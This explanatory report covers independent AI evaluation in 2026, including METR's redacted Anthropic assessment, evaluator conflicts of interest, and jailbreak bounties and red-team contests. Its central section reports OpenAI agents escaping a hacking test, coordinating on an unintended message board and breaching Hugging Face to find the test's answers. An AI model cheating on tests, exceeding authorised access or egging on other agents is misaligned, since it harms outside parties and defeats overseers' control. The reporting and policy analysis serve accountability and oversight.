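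METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, but METR said it was not confident in the finding and had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks.

The deep access let METR learn things that nobody could have learned by testing the models on sale. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, which also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

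### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

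The company told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to do the same, worsening the risks that worried METR.

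The second of these reasons is serious, because competitors would have copied the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace if the assessment had listed them. But the same reasoning could justify hiding the explanation for almost any worrying result. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and readers cannot tell whether each cut protected the world or the company. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material removed. Readers therefore can't examine the evidence for the conclusion METR was least sure of.

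Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing more. It could show the full version to a second evaluator, or to the government testers who already handle classified results, and let them say whether they agree with METR.

Readers can see redactions, but it is much harder for them to know what an evaluator left out or toned down before the company asked. METR and Redwood said that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made a similar admission about its relationships with companies. Neither admission shows that METR hid anything that mattered. But if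 METR, which takes no fees from AI companies, feels this pressure, an evaluator that depends on such fees probably feels it more.

### Where METR criticised Anthropic's own report

METR was much tougher on Anthropic than some critics expected. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) nevertheless concludes that it is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic chooses to allow.

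The essay appeared in September. Seven weeks later, alongside the acceleration assessment, METR published a review of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was clearly below two, though the private version left open that it was already there. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,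 research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

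METR had written a critical review before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent chapter of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

Gyges is therefore wrong if it claims that METR cannot say unwelcome things. Its point about authority still holds, because METR could compare the two versions of the report only after Anthropic had shown it both. Anthropic also had good reason to tolerate these criticisms. METR agreed with it that the overall risk was low, and a company looks more trustworthy to regulators and investors when it publishes criticism of itself. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would test the relationship more, and METR does not seem to have published one.

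### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the employees who explain what the data mean. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied the next day. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. OpenAI denied dismissing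 them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It did not identify the information, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak reports being told that the reason for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Korbak believed the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

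Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that OpenAI's remaining staff would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

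The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator could easily share more than the rules allow, and a company could enforce those rules more strictly once the evaluator had published something embarrassing. OpenAI's silence about the details may be ordinary discretion, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether its policies were as clear as it says.

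The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An engineer at OpenAI who gets a question from METR now knows that OpenAI dismissed three people over sensitive information, and that one of them says the reason was talking to METR. Unless the engineer knows exactly which answers the company permits, the safest reply is a vague one. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

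On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. This would help only if staff could speak without fear of dismissal. A company could easily assure them of this by listing in the evaluation contract what employees may disclose to the evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list. This would extend the safe harbour from testers to the employees they rely on.

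### Where the evaluators' money comes from

METR is better protected than most evaluators because it does not accept money from AI companies. Its web page lists donors such as The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Longview Philanthropy, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Under its conflict of interest policy, it tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

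METR accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than one project. Access probably matters even more to METR. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

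Donors can also have interests in the companies being tested. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so this overlap is weak evidence of bias and mostly reflects how few people have been willing to fund the field.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants. It has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and published joint research with OpenAI. It is unclear how much of its income comes from developers.

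In September Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier report that Anthropic is paying Faculty, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that this is not how the system should work. Accenture is so large that one evaluation fee hardly matters to it. The more important conflict is that Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude to other businesses, so a damaging report from Faculty could hurt its parent's sales.

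Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That is a good rule, but it does not obviously cover an evaluator whose investor or parent company has a stake in the result.

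### What happened to auditors and rating agencies

Other industries have much longer experience with evaluators chosen and paid by the companies they evaluate. Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's began doing so for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one charging borrowers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

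The later failures were much larger. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies' models had badly underestimated how far house prices could fall together. Fees also contributed, because the agencies knew that banks could take a security to another agency if the first was too strict.

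Financial auditors had a similar scandal with Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, although the company still pays for the audit.

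Inspection seems to help even when the payment doesn't change. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in America, comparing auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with auditors in countries that kept them out. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the tested company picks and pays the evaluator comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire an outside auditor each year. Those auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had other people repeat the measurements, they found the true figure was about 59%. For a randomly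 chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed all these things together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Rechecking may be the hardest to copy for AI. Anyone with the right instrument could measure the same chimney's smoke again, but nobody can recheck METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

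METR already has independent funding, which the auditors in Gujarat lacked before the experiment. But the company still decides whether METR tests its models, and another company could invite a more agreeable evaluator.

### Whether new laws change who picks and pays

The White House accord of September 2026 does not specify how companies should conduct the independent evaluations it calls for, so the signatories will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Over 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions would make evaluators bolder once chosen, but would not affect which evaluators companies choose.

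Illinois goes further by requiring third-party audits from 2028. Developers there will no longer be able to avoid a bad report by having no auditor, which improves on voluntary promises. But requiring an audit does not by itself prevent developers from choosing the auditor. If they hire their own, the arrangement will resemble corporate auditing before Enron, unless regulators also set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Few firms can do these audits yet, so developers may have little choice at first. Competition among auditors would lower prices but could also reward lenient auditors.

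Virginia is studying independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. The idea resembles a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The government sets the outcomes that each regulator must achieve and can take away its licence. The developer would still choose and pay its evaluator, but the evaluator would also answer to the government, and could lose its licence, and with it all its clients, if it approved a dangerous model.

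A study may also result in no change. In 2010 the United States Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could no longer choose the agencies themselves. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The Commission published its study in 2012 and has never set up such a board.

Whistleblower laws protect employees but don't restrict a company's choice of evaluator. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove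 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

That rule about proof could help someone whose employer put nothing in writing. But California protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to act on them. A private evaluator is none of these, even if the company invited it in. An engineer who found evidence of a catastrophic danger would therefore be better protected sending it to the attorney general than showing it to METR.

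## When a test reached another company's systems: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The investigation that brought METR into OpenAI's offices concerned a test that OpenAI ran on its own models, on its own computers. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well the models could hack, and had reduced their refusals so that the results would show their full ability. Some of the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI could test its own models without anyone's permission, but it could not authorize them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

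### Who noticed, and when

The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Their test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. The agents used previously unknown flaws to get from the test environment to the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the test's answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

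The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to the ExploitGym test, which they decide need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of an internal service that the agents use, and starts repairs |
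| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion by unknown AI agents, and has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert shows OpenAI suspicious activity on its own network |
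| 20 July | OpenAI connects this to Hugging Face, tells the company and begins shutting down the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took login credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, which could have spread the damage to the developers who download them. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model that had done most of the hacking,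 and reported the flaws in its test environment to the software's maker.

### Where OpenAI's permission ended

In conventional security testing, a contract lists the systems that testers may attack, and the testers read it before they start. HackerOne's AI safe harbour is similarly limited to systems that the company adopting it owns or controls. OpenAI also meant its test to stay within certain systems, but it relied on the software around the agents to keep them there.

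When that software failed, the agents reached parties that had not agreed to the test. Besides Hugging Face, these included the holders of four accounts on four other online services. The agents had found the login details for these accounts on the internet, but finding a leaked password doesn't give anyone permission to use the account.

Other companies had the same problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach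 incident* says that Google also reported unauthorised access during a test.

Two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed anything. An organisation that hasn't noticed cannot sue, and won't know to change its passwords, until the tester tells it what happened.

### Whether anyone broke in intentionally

The main CFAA offence requires intentional access. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it, or if anyone at OpenAI had meant it to happen. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI model chooses the act. Prosecutors cannot charge the model, so they would have to show intent by OpenAI or its staff, who had set up the test environment to prevent such a break-in.

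Even under the CFAA's recklessness offence, the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access, because the offence covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. An appeals court upheld the conviction of the Morris worm's author even though the worm spread and did damage without further instructions from him, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. In 2021, a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. Porsche had meant to send the update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI had not meant its agents to reach another company's systems.

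The warnings OpenAI received give a prosecutor a stronger argument. By 7 July, some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and others had found an internal service compromised. The company resumed its tests anyway, so a prosecutor could argue that it knew what would probably happen next. OpenAI replies, in effect, that no one person knew all the facts, and that the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how far the agents had been communicating with one another. A jury that believed this would probably not convict.

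An executive order of 2 June directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers. But no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the Hugging Face incident. PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026) lists news reports that Alabama had opened an investigation and that its attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

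### The claims Hugging Face did not bring

Hugging Face could have sued under the CFAA for its losses, but it would have faced the same argument about intent. A negligence claim would require showing only that OpenAI had taken too little care, and much of the evidence would come from OpenAI's report. But American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so Hugging Face might have recovered less than it spent. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who thinks the company operating an AI system is liable for what the system does and that "AI did it" is no excuse.

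The two companies were publicly friendly from the start. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cybersecurity defenders, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Delangue also asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed to either request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

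California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action, and that Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so it has little reason to sue. OpenAI and Hugging Face do not appear to have announced a settlement.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead. Its complaint of 29 September, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes in detail, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or "causes" someone else to access it. LASST also relies on a California rule, in force since January 2026, that prevents an AI system's developer or user from arguing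 as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This rule would help LASST, but it may not be enough to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The agents did not hack LASST, so it must also show that the incident harmed it in some other way. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance.

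LASST wants a court order that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### Why the testers' restraint was not enough

OpenAI's testers were a small group known to their employer, and they had careers to protect. No one has shown that any of them told an agent to attack Hugging Face. But the test involved too many agents for anyone to follow what they were all doing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that there were about 10,000 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not intended to exist, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

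Some agents held back. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning and concluded, "We should not." Another paused because it was about to do unauthorised harm, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Colleagues' disapproval discourages human researchers from going too far, but in this incident messages from other agents sometimes encouraged it.

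A careful security researcher would also have stopped once they had the answer. Most of the agents already had it but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the automated grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test earlier, but it is not clear that they were careless by the standards of the time. Agents often look for shortcuts in tests, and on 27 June the on-call staff had found activity only inside OpenAI's own network. They had to judge quickly whether something new was dangerous, and they had no firm rule for when to stop the test.

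OpenAI has since replaced some of that judgement with rules. Under the August plan, automated monitors read the reasoning of its more capable models during every test that gives them tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the test unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and put two separate layers of network controls around them.

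OpenAI believes its new monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may be worse at catching a different one. The company's wider review later found that agents had also targeted government websites. California Political Review reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models after those cases became public.

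### The senators' proposal

On 30 September 2026, the day after LASST sued, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) names the sponsors as Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. The senators argued that the bill would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026).

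Hawley chaired the hearing at which Painter spoke. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, a principle he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". The White House and much of the industry prefer voluntary commitments.

Strict liability means someone must pay for damage even if nobody proves intent or carelessness. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that Congress should consider it for cases where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability limited to those harms might not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

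There is a good case for applying strict liability to tests that harm outsiders. OpenAI chose the test, switched off the safeguards and built the barriers. Hugging Face had no say in this and had to clean up afterwards. If OpenAI had to pay for the damage, it would have more reason to spend on containment, and Hugging Face would not have to prove what anyone at OpenAI was thinking.

Several senators worried about slowing American companies while China carried on. A more specific worry is that liability would discourage the tests that reveal models' hacking abilities. A developer could reduce its risk by running fewer of these tests, or by leaving the safeguards on and accepting a reassuringly low score. Anthropic searched its old records voluntarily, but under strict liability its lawyers might have advised against it.

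This worry is weaker if the same law covers models after release. A developer that skipped the test would then risk paying for break-ins by its customers' agents, which could cost far more. A large company can also insure itself or simply pay. But the threat of prison might lead the most careful staff to refuse this work.

Small testers would have more to fear than OpenAI. Suppose Hanna used an AI agent to submit her chemistry questions, and it got into another company's server. As the agent's operator, she might be liable under the senators' bill even if she had taken sensible precautions. She would also have much less money to pay for the damage.

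A better rule would make developers pay for the damage their tests do to outsiders, and reserve criminal charges for people who intend a break-in or recklessly ignore warnings. For small testers, liability could depend on whether they had followed recognised precautions. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would have NIST write standards for securing AI agents.

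Developers would also need a duty to report break-ins, because liability alone gives them a reason to keep quiet. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require top AI companies to report incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

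## Open contests, bounties and anonymous testers

OpenAI's own staff ran the test that reached Hugging Face, and METR's researchers work under agreements with the companies they assess. Many people who attack AI models have no such tie to a developer. Some enter contests or apply for bounties, and others post their findings under a pseudonym. Their reasons for restraint vary widely.

| Setting | Who gets in | Scope | Secrecy | Pay | Main restraint |
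|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public event at a hacker conference, 2023 | Anyone who walks in | 21 set challenges | None apparent | Points | Little to gain from going further |
| Biological bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Named applicants whom the company accepts | Jailbreaks that unlock set biological questions | Non-disclosure agreement | Up to $50,000 (OpenAI) or $35,000 (Anthropic) | A contract |
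| Large online contest, 2025 | Anyone, with one registration each | Set kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents | Until 30 days after the contest | $171,800, shared among 161 people | The prize, and a reputation |
| Posting with no agreement | Anyone | Anything | None | Nothing from the developer | A reputation under a lasting pseudonym, or nothing |

### A public event with little at stake

In August 2023, leading AI companies let strangers attack their chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House by Mislove (2023), called it the first public event of its kind. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people tested eight models in two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000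 Messages* counts 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about 73 messages per person.

Participants came and went as they liked and picked challenges from a board like one on a television quiz show. The broadcaster KQED reported that a player earned 20 points for getting a model to defame a celebrity and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

The event needed very little professional restraint because the companies had agreed to it, the organisers chose the topics, and a chatbot's false story about a celebrity is of little use to anyone. For the same reason, it is a poor model for testing dangerous knowledge. The organisers could hardly have included Hanna's nerve agents among the topics and let a crowd leave with the answers.

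The companies had some influence over how the public learned the results. Authors from Cohere and Google wrote the findings report with Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers. They sent it to government, civil society and corporate partners for review before publication, and they describe their analysis as independent.

In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner of the conference's next contest explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model should and shouldn't do. This task is closer to a real evaluation than collecting embarrassing answers. Governments have copied the format too. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, held its second multilingual challenge in 2026.

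### Bounties that require a name and a signature

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. Both companies focus their programmes on biological weapons and choose who takes part.

OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the bounty for its GPT-5.5 model would become a permanent private programme, with the top reward raised from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000. It also takes applications, and gives accepted applicants a free version of the company's latest model to attack.

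Participants in both programmes sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and they belong to it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

The contract strongly deters participants from publishing, because the company knows who signed it and anyone who broke it would risk a lawsuit and lose any chance of further bounties. It does less to stop them from privately exploring what the model will reveal. A participant who finds a universal jailbreak could ask about other pathogens, far outside the questions the company set. Anthropic would have a fair chance of noticing, because it limits its free test model to authorised red teaming and one stated aim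 of the programme is to test the company's own monitoring. A participant who tried the same jailbreak from an unrelated account might be harder to catch.

By custom, software security researchers can threaten to publish a flaw if the company is slow to fix it, but bounty participants cannot. Anthropic alone also decides what a finding is worth, so a participant who thinks it has undervalued a serious flaw cannot ask outsiders to judge.

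The agreement prohibits participants from warning other companies without permission. That seems a mistake, since those companies' models may have the same flaw, and Anthropic's ordinary disclosure policy is less strict.

Hanna could not use either bounty to answer her question about amateurs and nerve agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry, but the spring 2026 version had five, all on biology. A winning entry also would not show whether an amateur could use the answers, and Hanna could not publish it in a journal.

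Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes its first bounty on these safeguards, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attempting jailbreaks for rewards of up to $15,000. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers logged over 300,000 exchanges and that four teams shared $55,000. The week of testing produced universal or nearly universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that the safeguards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

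### Contests that anyone can enter

Gray Swan, a security company that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, runs the best-known open contests. Its first contest, in autumn 2024, drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts to break 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. By May 2026 about 15,000 people were using its platform, as Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports, and some of the models they attacked had not yet been released.

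In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and three AI developers sponsored a month-long contest. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* allow one registration per person, forbid automated tools, and disqualify people who try to identify the anonymised models. Participants had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest, which meant about 59 days for an attack from the first day and 30 for one from the last. Both are well short of the usual 90 days.

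The prize money gave entrants a decent reason to obey the rules. Part of it went to the first person to break a model in every required way, and ties went to the faster entrant, so there was little reason to hoard a discovery. But Gray Swan paid only 161 of the thousands who took part, an average of about $1,070 each, and entrants with no hope of winning had nothing to lose by being disqualified.

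For the stronger players, reputation probably matters more than money. The top ten in 2025 got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the Institute. Gray Swan promises that *Proving Ground*, its series of weekly challenges, will give players a public track record that leads to paid security work. Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year, according to Forbes. That is less than $10 a challenge, so money was evidently not his main motive.

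Gray Swan benefits commercially from this work. In 2025 it told contestants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. A year later, Forbes reported that it uses data from the platform to train an automated attacker and a product that blocks harmful prompts. The policy may have changed, or the earlier statement may have covered only that contest. People who voluntarily keep a company's secrets will want to know how it uses them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI's models are among those the contestants attack.

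An open contest can also do without secrecy rules if failure harms nobody except the organiser. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs contests with cryptocurrency prizes, announced in March that 14,959 people had tried to talk an AI agent into handing over its prize fund. They sent 64,526 prompts, and five people succeeded and collected more than $28,000. Entrants had good reason to keep a promising approach secret until it worked, because someone else could have used it to take the money, but the prize gave them no reason to keep it secret afterwards.

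### What a pseudonym is worth

Many people test models without joining a contest or bounty programme. They buy an ordinary subscription, get a model to misbehave and post the result. Nobody knows how many there are. The developer's terms of service usually forbid this, but the company can enforce them only against an account it can identify, and an anonymous poster can often open another account.

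Developers mostly respond after the fact. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords, and that it had several ways to respond quickly. Its bounty programme is partly an attempt to bring in anonymous testers by giving them one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. The programme will appeal more to testers who want money than to those who want credit, since participants cannot talk about what they found.

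A long-used pseudonym can restrain its owner almost as well as a legal name. The hacker Rain Forest Puppy wrote one of the first disclosure policies under that pseudonym, and other researchers could judge him by how he behaved. A person with a similar following today could lose paid work and invitations by publishing something reckless. Someone who creates an account for a single post has no reputation to lose. If he posts a method for getting weapons advice from a model, other users can only condemn an account he has already abandoned.

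Established pseudonyms are probably rare. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer tool curl, writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that most people who report flaws to the project have never reported one before, and that many use pseudonyms. Stenberg doesn't mind, because the team cares about whether the flaw is real. That works for private reports, which the maintainers can check before anyone acts on them, but a public post reaches attackers at the same time as everyone else.

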